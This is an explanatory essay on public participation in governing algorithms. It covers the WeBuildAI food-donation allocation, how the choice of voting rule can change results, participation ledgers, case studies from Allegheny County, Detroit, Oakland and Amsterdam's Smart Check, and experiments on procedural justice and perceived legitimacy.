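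The researchers invited staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations to take part and paid them $10 an hour. They used earlier interviews to choose eight factors for the formula, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and said which one in each pair should get the food.

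A program learned a set of weights from each participant's answers. It gave a recipient *x* the score β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₈*x*₈, where *x*₁ to *x*₈ are the recipient's values on the eight factors and β₁ to β₈ are the participant's weights. If a volunteer kept choosing poorer neighbourhoods despite a longer drive, the program would give poverty a large weight compared with travel time.

Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves by giving points to each factor. *WeBuildAI* reports that of the 15 people who completed all the sessions, ten chose their learned model and five chose their own rule. One of the five, who directed a shelter and food pantry, kept his rule even though it matched his answers to new questions only 76 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the learned model. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from reactions to individual cases.

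The way the researchers asked their questions seems to have affected the answers. One staff member gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. In the invented city, claimants who read individual case files might likewise settle on a different threshold from claimants who discuss how many needless investigations are acceptable in general. Whoever plans the meeting chooses which of these the claimants do.

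The researchers combined the models using the Borda rule. Each time a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. A model gives *m* − *k* points to the recipient it ranks in position *k* out of *m*, so with 100 recipients, the first gets 99 points, the second 98 and the last none. The program adds up the points from all the models and ranks the recipients by total.

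All but one of the participants who discussed whether votes should be equal thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to the staff of 412 Food Rescue, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Three employees shared the staff's votes, while eight people from recipient organisations shared theirs, so each employee's model counted about five times as much as that of someone from a recipient organisation. Participants justified the staff's larger share by saying that the staff knew the whole operation. But the staff already had another advantage, because the program only recommended twelve recipients and a human dispatcher made the final choice.

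The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues left them out because they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and the organisation had no contact details for them. The staff of food pantries and shelters were supposed to represent their interests. The reasons for excluding them are understandable for a first trial, but the people with perhaps the most at stake took no part in building the rule.

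The researchers tested the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. It spread the food more evenly than the human dispatchers had. The half of the recipient organisations that got the least food would have received about 20 percent of donations instead of 5 percent. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 100 when one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The food would have gone to poorer neighbourhoods, and the median distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

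These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation that included only some of the practical limits dispatchers face. They also don't show how much participation contributed, because the researchers compared their algorithm with human dispatchers and random choice, but not with a formula that experts wrote without participants. Random choice spread the food more evenly than the algorithm did, with a Gini index of 32.

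Such a system also lets people keep voting without being asked again. Delgado and colleagues (2021) describe a participant's model that will vote on resource allocation for an unspecified time, even if the participant's preferences change. Anyone who adopts this method should give participants an easy way to retrain or withdraw their models.

### Nine panellists and three options

The rule for combining people's views can decide the result even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose the invented city sets up a panel of nine people and promises to do whatever the panel chooses. The panel can have the model score claimants (A), check claimants at random (B), or introduce no new screening (C). The panellists rank the options as follows.

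| Number of panellists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality rule, each panellist votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. A wins with four votes, although five of the nine panellists rank it last. Under the Borda rule, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice none. A then gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, B gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11, and C gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, so B wins. The city could also hold a runoff between the two options with the most first choices. This would eliminate B, whose two supporters prefer C to A, and C would win by five votes to four. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each of these three ordinary rules.

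An official who knew the rankings in advance could therefore get whichever result she liked by choosing the rule. She could also influence the result by choosing which options to offer. If the city doesn't offer random checks, perhaps because its vendor doesn't sell them, C beats A by five to four. If the city doesn't let the panel refuse new screening, B beats A by the same margin.

Adding an option can also change the winner. Suppose the vendor proposes a second, slightly worse version of its model, and every panellist ranks it immediately below A. With four options, the Borda rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so A gets 17 points, B 16, C 13 and the worse model 8. Adding the worse model has made A the winner, even though no panellist ranks it first. A's four supporters now rank the worse model between A and B, which doubles A's lead over B on their ballots from one point to two. On the other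 five ballots, B's lead over A is unchanged.

The food-donation system could have the same problem, since 46 new recipients joined its list in five months and each could change the order of two older ones. The effect there would probably be small and unintended, but a vendor competing for a contract in the invented city might well change the order on purpose.

The choice between A, B and C is not arbitrary. In head-to-head comparisons, B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, and many voting theorists think that an option which beats every other should win. But some sets of rankings produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no option beats all the others. The city can at least choose the voting rule before anyone knows how the panellists will vote, and let the panellists add their own options. It should be suspicious if the vendor suddenly proposes a new option.

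Participants rarely get this much control. Delgado and colleagues found in 2021 that the people in charge of a project usually decided who counted as a stakeholder and whether participants had to reach a consensus. They note in a later review that ranking methods often rely on technical experts to set the options beforehand. Participants who dislike all the options can say so only if they have somewhere to write it down.

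*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way to give participants control earlier in the process of deciding which projects to fund. A citizens' committee first defines the areas in which projects should make a difference. These areas become parameters of the algorithm that allocates the money, so the committee has already affected which projects can win funding by the time the final calculation is run. Afterwards, each participant gets a "voting receipt" that shows how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget. A similar receipt in the invented city could show a panellist whether her ranking made any difference.

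How a process counts neutral judgements can also matter. *The urban right to AI* reports a workshop in which Montréal residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an image generator, the original and one that had learned from local people's preferences. The adapted version won 700 of the 2,100 judgements, the original won 300, and 1,100 were neutral. Support for the adapted version is therefore 70 percent if one ignores the neutral judgements and 33 percent if one includes them. The thesis recommends keeping a record of neutrality and disagreement instead of forcing them into a single score, which is good advice for a city that is still discussing a plan. A city that has to set a threshold must eventually pick one number, but it can publish the record beside it.

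### Public input to the rules for chatbots

AI companies and researchers have tried to collect public views on how chatbots should behave, and some have used language models to add options beyond a fixed list. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes a project in which participants proposed rules for how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. GPT-4 then wrote new rules that it predicted more people would support. In another project, a language model drafted policies from an online discussion, and the organisers chose which drafts to develop and which experts would refine them before the public voted. Both methods widen the choice, but somebody still decides how to instruct the model or which of its drafts to keep. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with its Model Spec,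 the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed parts of the document as a result, but the company decided which changes to accept. Newer research would let many groups contribute parts of an AI system, which could give them a stronger claim to help govern it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the contributed models could rank the options in a decision and combine their rankings with the Borda rule, as in the food-donation project. This is still only a proposal, and the researchers themselves assembled and ran the systems they tested.

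## Checking what participation changed

Suppose a claimant on the invented city's panel explains that people who lose a tenancy often move several times in a year. A year later she asks what the city did with her remark, and an official tells her that it held four meetings, heard from 40 claimants and considered all their feedback. All of this could be true even if nobody passed her remark on to the vendor.

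To answer her properly, the official needs to know what she said, who decided what to do about it, and why. He also needs a dated copy of the plan from before she spoke, in case the vendor had already decided to remove changes of address from the model.

### The participation ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that organisations keep this kind of information in a "participation ledger", a database that links what people contributed to what developers later changed. The proposal draws on four urban planning projects. In one, WeDesign+, people at public consultations design public spaces together by typing descriptions, or prompts, into an image generator and then editing them. At one workshop, 29 participants wrote 440 prompts. Participants also asked for changes to the tool, such as safety restrictions and support for more languages.

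Conversations like these move quickly. Someone edits a prompt, someone else objects, the group compromises, and often only the final image is saved. Unless somebody writes down why the group changed the wording, the developers can't tell later which edits came from a serious concern and which from taste.

Mushkani explains the ledger with an imagined WeDesign+ workshop. Participants ask for pictures of a waterfront promenade and notice that the pictures show no continuous path for wheelchairs. A facilitator creates a *contribution* record containing the prompt, the participants' reasons and the terms on which developers may reuse them. In a sample entry, a resident known only as P12 receives 50 Canadian dollars and agrees to three years' storage. The developers then add ramps and continuous paths to the tool's standard prompt. They log this as a *change*, cite the contributions behind it,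 and identify the version of the *artifact* they altered, which may be a dataset, a model, a set of prompts or a policy.

Next they write a *test*, here a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined. Whenever someone runs the test on a version of the model, the ledger records the result as an *evaluation run*. The first version passes. The developers later install a second version, which fails, and the paths are missing again. An ordinary consultation report would not help at that point, because it would still list the problem as solved. With the ledger, a "steward", such as a community organisation authorised to act for participants, can issue a *voucher* that pauses the image generator until it passes the test. A *credit* then records that the participants' test caught the fault, and the organisation running the tool can pay them for it.

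Repeating the test seems the most useful part of this design, since vendors often replace a model long after a consultation has ended. In the invented city, officials could turn the claimant's remark into a test by running the model on the files of 100 blameless claimants who moved often. If the model flagged 30 of them before the vendor changed it and 5 afterwards, the city can tell her what the change achieved. If the next update raises the number to 28, the city can find out before it investigates anyone.

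The links in the ledger are less reliable than the tests because, as Mushkani acknowledges, they record only what developers claim to have changed in response to a contribution. A developer can link a popular suggestion to a change she was going to make anyway, or leave out an embarrassing complaint that prompted a change. People can add entries to the ledger but can't rewrite old ones without leaving a trace, so a complaint is protected only if someone entered it. Vouchers can switch off the tool in the city's own offices if the city has agreed to honour them, but they can't make the vendor change its product for anyone else.

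Mushkani checked how much of the ledger's required information the four projects had documented, but has not tested the ledger in a working public service. None of the projects gave a full account of which contributions led to which changes, and only WeDesign+ stated how it paid participants. Mushkani had co-written papers on at least three of the four, so hostility to the projects can't explain these findings. However, the teams may have kept records they never published.

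The ledger also handles refusals badly, because none of its seven record types is for a decision to change nothing. If claimants ask the invented city to drop the fraud model and officials refuse, a facilitator can log the request as a contribution, but there is no change to attach to it and no before-and-after test to write. The closest type is a voucher, which a steward can use to ask for a pause, and the ledger tracks how the organisation resolves it. But a pause usually lasts until the system meets some condition, and some people object to a system under any conditions. As a result, a request that officials debated for weeks and then rejected looks the same in the ledger as one they never read. The city could add an eighth type, a response, and require officials to write one for every contribution, giving the reason for the decision and the name of whoever made it.

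### Five questions to ask of an official document

Others doubt that better records would help much. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the way institutions document participation partly explains why it changes so little. They read 22 documents about three American public systems: eight on child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, seven on police facial recognition in Detroit and seven on surveillance rules in Oakland. Most were official papers such as contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances, and a few came from community groups, journalists and a lawsuit.

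They coded each document in five categories:

- *Voice representation* is how the people affected appear in the text: in their own words, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all.
- *Input language* is the vocabulary for what people contributed, such as "feedback", "concerns" or "refusal".
- *Decision language* is how the institution justifies what it decided, for example by calling the decision "data-driven".
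- *Structural position* is where people's views stand in the document. They might be in an appendix, or they might be something the institution must consider before it can act.
- *Absence markers* are claims that people made elsewhere, according to other evidence, and that the document omits.

Pandey and Saxena demonstrate the method on a statement in an FAQ that Allegheny County updated in 2019. The county called community engagement a priority and wrote that it had asked for the community's views at various meetings, six of them specifically about the project. Under voice representation, the only speaker is the county, with no family represented. Under input language, the county describes the community's contribution only by calling engagement a priority and counting meetings. The statement contains no decision language because the county gives no reason in it for any decision, though elsewhere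 in the document it defends the tool by citing its accuracy. The statement's prominent structural position makes engagement look central to the project. The statement leaves out what people said at the six meetings, and this omission is the absence marker.

This is a careful reading, but a list of frequently asked questions wouldn't normally include the minutes of a meeting, so the omission matters only if the county's longer documents leave out the same information.

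### Allegheny County's six meetings

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored a family's risk when someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. The score helps staff decide whether to investigate. The county spent four years on a process that included competitive procurement, an outside ethical review and two evaluations. According to Pandey and Saxena, the county regarded this process as a model of responsible AI governance.

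The 2018 process evaluation lists the people the county consulted: its own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which affected families took part, only documents in which families supplied the data. The "community" whose input the county sought seems to have consisted largely of professionals. At the meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new information about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. This answered a reasonable question, but it didn't address whether the county should score families at all.

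In a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, which Pandey and Saxena cite, some affected families objected to treating signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered this objection. The ethical reviewers wrote that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument. A parent might have replied that if officials already investigate poor families more readily than others, a tool can predict official action accurately and still be unfair to the poor.

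One weakness in the evidence for this omission is that none of the eight Allegheny documents is listed as a community group's text, although Pandey and Saxena intended to include one for each case to compare with the official version. They know about the families' objection from research outside their collection. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-authored that research, was also lead author of the county's 2017 report on how the tool was built, so by 2019 the objection had reached at least one developer who could have acted on it. By then the tool had been running for about three years, and the county may never have answered the objection.

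Counting meetings can also miss people who had influence. Pandey and Saxena cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in how often the county chose to investigate. Hotline staff reduced this to 9 percent by looking at each case more broadly and allowing for the tool's limitations. They did this as part of their ordinary work, so a count of engagement events would not include it.

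### The vote in Detroit

In 2017 Detroit police began using facial recognition with Project Green Light, a network of cameras that send them live video. Pandey and Saxena report that the city signed the contract with the supplier, DataWorks Plus, without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights organisations had publicly opposed the technology at several council hearings.

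On September 29, 2020, the council voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the meeting that the city was using facial recognition against Black residents although the technology was "racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". Councilmember James Tate defended his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

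Pandey and Saxena think the council turned Petty's point into a preference that it could outweigh. They borrow the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony and witnessing. As they apply it, testimony is what officials can write down as a concern or preference, while witnessing means describing a harm that doesn't fit the officials' categories. Petty was asking what it means for a majority-Black city to accept surveillance that whiter cities reject, and a tally of speakers for and against can't capture that. Pandey and Saxena add that speaking for years without a real reply can wear away people's sense that they are political agents, and they cite Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted".

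Detroit still arguably differs from Allegheny County, because elected members heard the demand to stop, at least one gave a reason for refusing it, and the council voted. Tate's reason was also relevant, since many victims of crime in Detroit are Black residents. But it didn't answer Petty's objection. If the software misidentifies Black people more often, it may lead the police to the wrong person, which doesn't help the victim. A proper answer would have explained why the council expected facial recognition to do more good than harm despite such errors.

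Someone on the council may have explained this. For their account of the meeting, Pandey and Saxena rely on a report by WDET, a local radio station, rather than minutes or a recording. A reporter has room for only a few quotations from a long meeting, so we can't conclude from the report that nobody answered Petty.

The campaign had some effect. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena object to an exception that lets the police proceed without the usual approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope". Letting the police decide what counts as an emergency is much harder to defend than having an exception for emergencies. A ledger entry on the campaigners' influence would have to include both the new requirement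 and the exception, since mentioning only the ordinance would overstate their success.

### Review before approval in Oakland

Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance centre connected with the city's port. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, amended in 2021, the elected council must approve any surveillance technology before a department acquires it. Before giving approval, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights and liberties are protected.

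Pandey and Saxena compare this rule with Allegheny County's statement about its six meetings. Allegheny presents engagement as something the county produced, whereas Oakland's council can't lawfully approve a purchase until the commission has reviewed it. Anyone with the right documents can check whether a commission reviewed a camera system before the council approved it, but nobody can prove that a county failed to treat engagement as a priority.

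The commission, nine volunteers with no full-time staff, had difficulty getting the documents. In 2021 an organisation called Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had violated the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena don't report how the lawsuit ended. Still, unlike Allegheny's families, Secure Justice could point to a specific legal duty.

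Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's partial success to four conditions: the power to refuse was in the law before any particular consultation began, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the institution had to justify the technology, and it had to report every year. They call the power to refuse binding, but it belongs to the elected council, which must consider the commission's advice and may then reject it. They also give no example of a technology that the commission stopped or altered. Oakland is therefore good evidence of how to write a rule that makes influence possible. Measuring how much influence the commission had would require comparing each recommendation with the council's vote and with what the police did afterwards.

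### Whether record-keeping filters out the demand to stop

Pandey and Saxena call the pattern they see in all three cities the "legibility trap". The name comes from the anthropologist James Scott, who argued that states simplify societies into categories that officials can count and administer. An agency can account only for the participation it has documented, and it usually chooses the format of those records before it meets any participants. The contributions that would restrain the agency most tend not to fit that format. A form that asks for "suggested improvements", for instance, has no place for a demand not to deploy the system. Pandey and Saxena conclude that more sincere facilitators can't solve the problem, and that more detailed records would still leave out contributions that don't fit.

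If they are right, the ledger could make matters worse. A facilitator turns a conversation into fields, links and tests, and anything that can't be recorded this way may be lost. The ledger has no record for refusals, which is the sort of gap they predict. Mushkani shares part of the worry and warns that organisations may focus on filling in fields instead of sharing power.

But the 22 documents don't support the strongest form of the claim, that demands for non-deployment are "systematically absent from every official record". Pandey and Saxena count the WDET report as part of Detroit's record, and it contains Petty's objection. They see filtering when a document leaves out a demand, and if the demand does appear, they argue that officials reduced it to a preference. The second complaint may well be fair, but it concerns how the council weighed the demand, and recording the demand perfectly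 would not have changed the vote.

The filtering may sometimes happen before anyone takes notes. Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI?* that methods from product design concentrate on improving an existing product, so people have fewer chances to challenge its premise. If the organisers of a workshop only ask how a risk score should look on the screen, an accurate record will contain opinions about the display. Comparing a recording of a meeting with the official summary could separate the two explanations. If participants demanded a halt and the summary left it out, its writer did the filtering. If the demand isn't on the recording either, the next things to check are the agenda and the guest list.

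Pandey and Saxena could not make this comparison because they studied only documents. They chose this method to examine what institutions write rather than what officials remember. It suits a claim about official language, but it can't show whether an official answered a parent by telephone, whether families attended as members of an advocacy group, or whether an agency quietly dropped an idea after a complaint.

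The two researchers also chose the three cases because each seemed to illustrate a different form of the trap. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it can't show how common the trap is, and all three places are American cities or counties with well-organised opposition. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they didn't publish how often they had agreed. Most of their disagreements were about the boundary between input language and absence markers, and the claim about filtering depends heavily on absence markers. They recommend that future studies use explicit rules and additional coders.

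To their credit, they say what would prove them wrong: one public AI system over which a community gained real accountability through good design methods, without outside legal authority. They found none. (The kidney allocation rule comes close, though federal civil rights officials helped to change it.)

The two papers are similar in practice. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish demands for non-deployment and dissenting testimony, which is a call for better records. They also want laws and independent bodies that can make an agency respond, and Mushkani admits that a ledger can't enforce itself. The Oakland lawsuit illustrates why both records and enforcement are necessary. Because of the ordinance, the file of unanswered requests was evidence that someone had broken the law rather than merely a list of grievances, and Secure Justice would have struggled to make its case without that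 file.

### What became of the Amsterdam council's advice

In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop Smart Check. It gave several reasons, which are listed on openresearch.amsterdam, and they had different outcomes.

| What the council said | What happened afterwards | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Age and similar variables make the model discriminatory | The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables | The city attributes the removal of variables to the council's feedback |
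| The city would process too much personal data to find a few irregularities | The developers took more care to demonstrate responsible use of data | The city mentions this alongside the council's feedback |
| The city uses algorithms without transparency or democratic control | The city published a register entry in 2023, but told elected councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start | None stated |
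| The city should stop the experiment | The pilot went ahead, and the alderman ended the project in November 2023 | None stated |

The best-documented success is the removal of age from the model. The city can enter a contribution and a change in the ledger, but it would still need a test. A model without age can still treat younger and older applicants differently if other variables, such as assets, vary with age. According to the Algorithm Register, the city's analysis before the pilot found that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing age.

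A test can also miss harm to groups it doesn't cover. The developers later adjusted the training data so that the model would wrongly flag similar shares of applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. The adjustment largely worked, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. If the city had tested only for bias by nationality, it would have judged the adjustment a success.

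The response to the objection about personal data was weaker. Handling data responsibly doesn't make it proportionate to check every applicant for the sake of a few irregularities.

The city did not follow the request to stop, and neither the published investigation nor the city's published accounts report a reasoned reply to it, though one may exist in unpublished correspondence. The closest thing to a reply is a comment that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later made to the journalists whose work the Pulitzer Center republished. He doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" and its members feared another scandal. This may explain why officials stopped trying to persuade the council, but it doesn't show that the council was wrong. Dutch authorities had recently used an algorithm to help accuse tens of thousands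 of parents of fraud, so the members had reason to be afraid. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot.

De Koning could fairly reply that nobody yet knew how the model would perform, since the city ran its first bias tests on the initial model in May 2022, two months after the advice. Officials could therefore have refused the advice and explained that caseworkers' decisions might be biased too, that a limited pilot would help compare them with the model's, and that they would stop if the model discriminated. The council might still have objected to experimenting on people who needed the money, but it could have responded to the city's reasons and held the city to its promise to stop.

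A few months after the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, he told the city council that it would have been very hard for him to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city writes that the concerns of elected councillors, who agreed with his decision in April 2024, reflected those of the Participation Council. But people can share a concern without influencing one another. Interviews with the alderman, or notes from his office, might show whether he had the claimants' advice in mind.

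The city's documents give some support to Pandey and Saxena. The entry in the Algorithm Register doesn't mention the Participation Council. A summary by Open Research Amsterdam says the council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", which sounds as if the council wanted the algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes members who "sharply criticized the project". But the city's longer account states plainly that the council wanted the project to stop. One official document can include a demand that another omits, so it would be rash to judge the city by a single document.

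### Telling a refusal from silence

When a plan stays the same after people object to it, it can be hard to tell from outside whether officials considered the objections. People often feel that nobody listened when their objections were considered and rejected, and officials often claim to have weighed everything even when they didn't listen. Officials have disregarded input if nobody with the power to act on it considered it. They have answered and rejected it if someone with that power understood the point and gave a reason that bears on it.

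By this standard, Allegheny's documents contain no sign that the county considered the families' challenge to the tool's premise. Detroit's council rejected the demand to stop for a reason that did not address much of the objection. Amsterdam adopted some of the claimants' advice but has published no answer to the most important part. These findings don't establish whether the decisions were right, since officials might ignore a bad suggestion or reject a good one after a thorough debate.

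A written answer can also be a sham, for example if an official writes the reasons long after the decision. It is harder to fake an answer that restates the objection in terms the objector would accept, names the person who decided and specifies what evidence would change the decision. Dates also help to expose a sham. If the invented city signs its contract in March and answers the claimants' objections to it in May, the answer can't have been part of the decision.

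Officials can mislead with accurate figures if they report only how many suggestions they accepted. Suppose claimants make 60 suggestions, of which 45 concern the wording of letters and forms and 15 would limit whom the model scores. If the city adopts 42 of the wording changes and none of the limits, it can truthfully announce that it adopted 70 percent of the suggestions. Anyone checking should therefore sort suggestions by how much they would restrain the city before counting them.

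Answering advice point by point is not especially difficult. The executive of Haarlem, another Dutch city, did so in its *Collegebrief naar aanleiding van het advies van de Participatieraad*, a letter about a draft ordinance unrelated to AI. The letter gives each piece of advice in italics, followed by a reply. The first piece of advice was to define the word "client", which is easier to answer than a demand to abandon a project.

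Amsterdam required less of its officials. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the claimants' council, required the city's executive to weigh the council's advice expressly when making decisions, but didn't require it to explain why it rejected any of that advice. If officials don't have to give reasons, it is almost impossible to check whether they weighed the advice.

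The city abolished the council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city created a successor under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The executive appoints the new council's members and chair, and nobody who served on the old council may join. The new ordinance again requires the executive to weigh the council's advice but does not require it to explain a refusal.

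Amsterdam's district boards have a better arrangement. Under rules in the Gemeenteblad (2025), the municipal gazette, the executive or the mayor must tell the boards how their advice was used and give written reasons if a proposal departs from that advice. The city could give benefit claimants the same right by adding a sentence or two to the ordinance governing their council.

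## Measuring whether people accept the workflow

Officials can answer every piece of advice in writing and still not convince the people who gave it. Suppose 40 claimants in the invented city discuss the threshold, and the city explains which of their requests it rejected and why. The city then surveys claimants on whether the fraud checks are fair. Of the 40 who took part, 70 percent say yes, compared with 45 percent of the others. This gap doesn't show that taking part changed people's views, because claimants who already trusted officials may have been more willing to come. Even a good survey would measure only perceived legitimacy, which is weak evidence that the city has a right to its power.

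### Isolating the effect of having a say

Researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets a say. The city could pick 400 claimants at random, then randomly invite 200 of them to a meeting about the threshold. Trusting and suspicious claimants should be about equally common among the invited and the uninvited, so a large difference between the two groups' later answers probably comes from the invitation.

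The comparison has to include invited people who don't attend. Suppose 80 of the 200 invited claimants attend, and 70 percent of them later call the checks fair, compared with 40 percent of the 120 absentees and 50 percent of a group that wasn't invited. Acceptance in the whole invited group is (80 × 0.7 + 120 × 0.4) / 200, or 52 percent, which is 2 points higher than in the uninvited group. Acceptance among attendees alone is 20 points higher. If the invitation affected only those who came, it raised their acceptance by 2 / 0.4 = 5 points, and the other 15 points reflect who chose to attend. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

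Researchers also need to know who got what they wanted. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed results from 45 groups of people, including bank employees, workers facing layoffs and volunteers in laboratories. A fair procedure affected people's reactions most when the outcome was bad for them. In one experiment, Jerald Greenberg paid people for clerical work and gave them a chance to steal money. They stole the most when both their pay and the way he had set it were unfair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the studies into a single estimate because the studies measured such different reactions, so the review shows that the pattern is common but not how strong it usually is.

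This is why many experiments focus on losers' consent, the acceptance of a decision as fair by people who wanted a different one. To measure it, researchers record what people want before announcing the decision, then look separately at those who lost, because an overall average can hide their views. For example, if 90 percent of a city's adults get the threshold they wanted and 85 percent of those call it fair, about 80 percent of all adults will call it fair even if only 40 percent of the losers do.

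A good questionnaire also measures feeling heard, trust and willingness to comply separately. A claimant may feel that an official heard her but still not trust his decision, and she may comply with a decision she distrusts because she needs the money. If researchers average the three measures into one legitimacy score, a big rise in feeling heard can look like an improvement in all of them. Feeling heard is probably the easiest to raise, since someone who has just answered questions for an hour is likely to report that somebody listened.

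### Voice and influence in human decisions

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether giving an opinion makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the decision. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before he decided on the target, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only after the decision still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

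Part of the benefit of voice therefore seems not to depend on influence. This should worry anyone who uses fairness ratings to judge a consultation. If the invented city signed its contract before inviting comments, it might still get better ratings than a city that invited none.

Voice can also backfire. Robert Folger, whose experiments in the 1970s helped establish the term "voice" in this research, described a "frustration effect". People who had stated their case and got a poor result were sometimes more dissatisfied than people who had never had the chance, for example when they learned that a peer also thought the result unfair. A claimant who spends four evenings at meetings arguing for the high threshold may resent the low one more than a neighbour who never heard of the meetings. She is also likely to meet other claimants at the meetings who agree with her.

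In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen (2017) used two survey experiments with members of the general population to test whether real influence makes decisions more acceptable than voice alone does. Respondents who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who didn't, whereas influence over the decision generally made no difference. These results don't show how much involvement people want, because people may want a vote very much and still be just as unhappy as those without one when the decision goes against them. Arnesen therefore goes too far in taking the results as support for the view that citizens want as little involvement in decisions as possible.

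Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that participation does help, in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*. They asked 2,083 South Korean adults whether they supported two imaginary local plans, one to spend more on a public park and one to merge schools. Respondents then read how the local government had reached its decision, in a description that randomly included or omitted forums where citizens discussed the plan. The forums raised respondents' belief that the process was legitimate, whether or not they got their way. The effect was much larger among people who distrusted political elites, and minimal among those who didn't. Benefit claimants who think officials look after themselves might react in the same way, although a fraud investigation is much more serious than a new park.

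Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of twelve experiments by Werner and Marien, in which people thought participatory processes fairer even when they disagreed with the decision. They also cite Esaiasson and colleagues, who found that getting the outcome one wants matters most. These findings can both be true if participation makes losing somewhat easier to accept but still far less pleasant than winning. Doherty and Wolak add that people judge clearly fair and clearly unfair procedures impartially, but judge doubtful ones by whether they like the result. If that is right, a half-hearted consultation may do little to make losers accept the decision, because they will be the first to notice its defects.

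The Korean respondents did not attend a forum but learned that other citizens had, which is different from speaking to an experimenter about your own target. If 40 of the invented city's 10,000 claimants take part, the experiments on people's own voice are relevant to those 40, while the Korean experiment is closer to the situation of the other 9,960.

### Control over an algorithm's allocation

Min Kyung Lee, who led the food-donation project in Pittsburgh, also studied how people react when an algorithm divides goods among them. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of making such an algorithm more acceptable: explaining its general rules, explaining the particular result, and giving groups control over the outcome. A group with control could try other divisions, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation.

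Explaining the rules did not make the algorithm seem fairer. Explaining the result raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others, presumably because some people learned how they had done worse than others. Giving people control over the result consistently raised perceived fairness, yet Wielinga and Buijsman report that 80 percent of the groups left the algorithm's division unchanged.

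Those groups had influence because they could have changed the division, but they chose not to use it. Wielinga and Buijsman think the division may have seemed fairer because people had the opportunity to discuss it, or because they saw that nobody had overlooked a better one. They admit that people may instead have approved of the procedure because they concluded that the division was the best available. Lee and colleagues themselves emphasise that control let people see the limits of any possible division and brought human judgment into the final decision.

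A further experiment could separate these explanations. One set of groups could discuss the division without being able to change it, another could look through the alternatives without discussing them, and a third could do both and then choose a division. If the groups that only looked through the alternatives were as satisfied as the groups that chose, information would explain most of the satisfaction.

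In the laboratory experiment, the same participants rated the algorithm under different conditions. Comparing each person's ratings across conditions is more precise than comparing ratings from different people, but what participants learn under one condition can affect how they react to the next.

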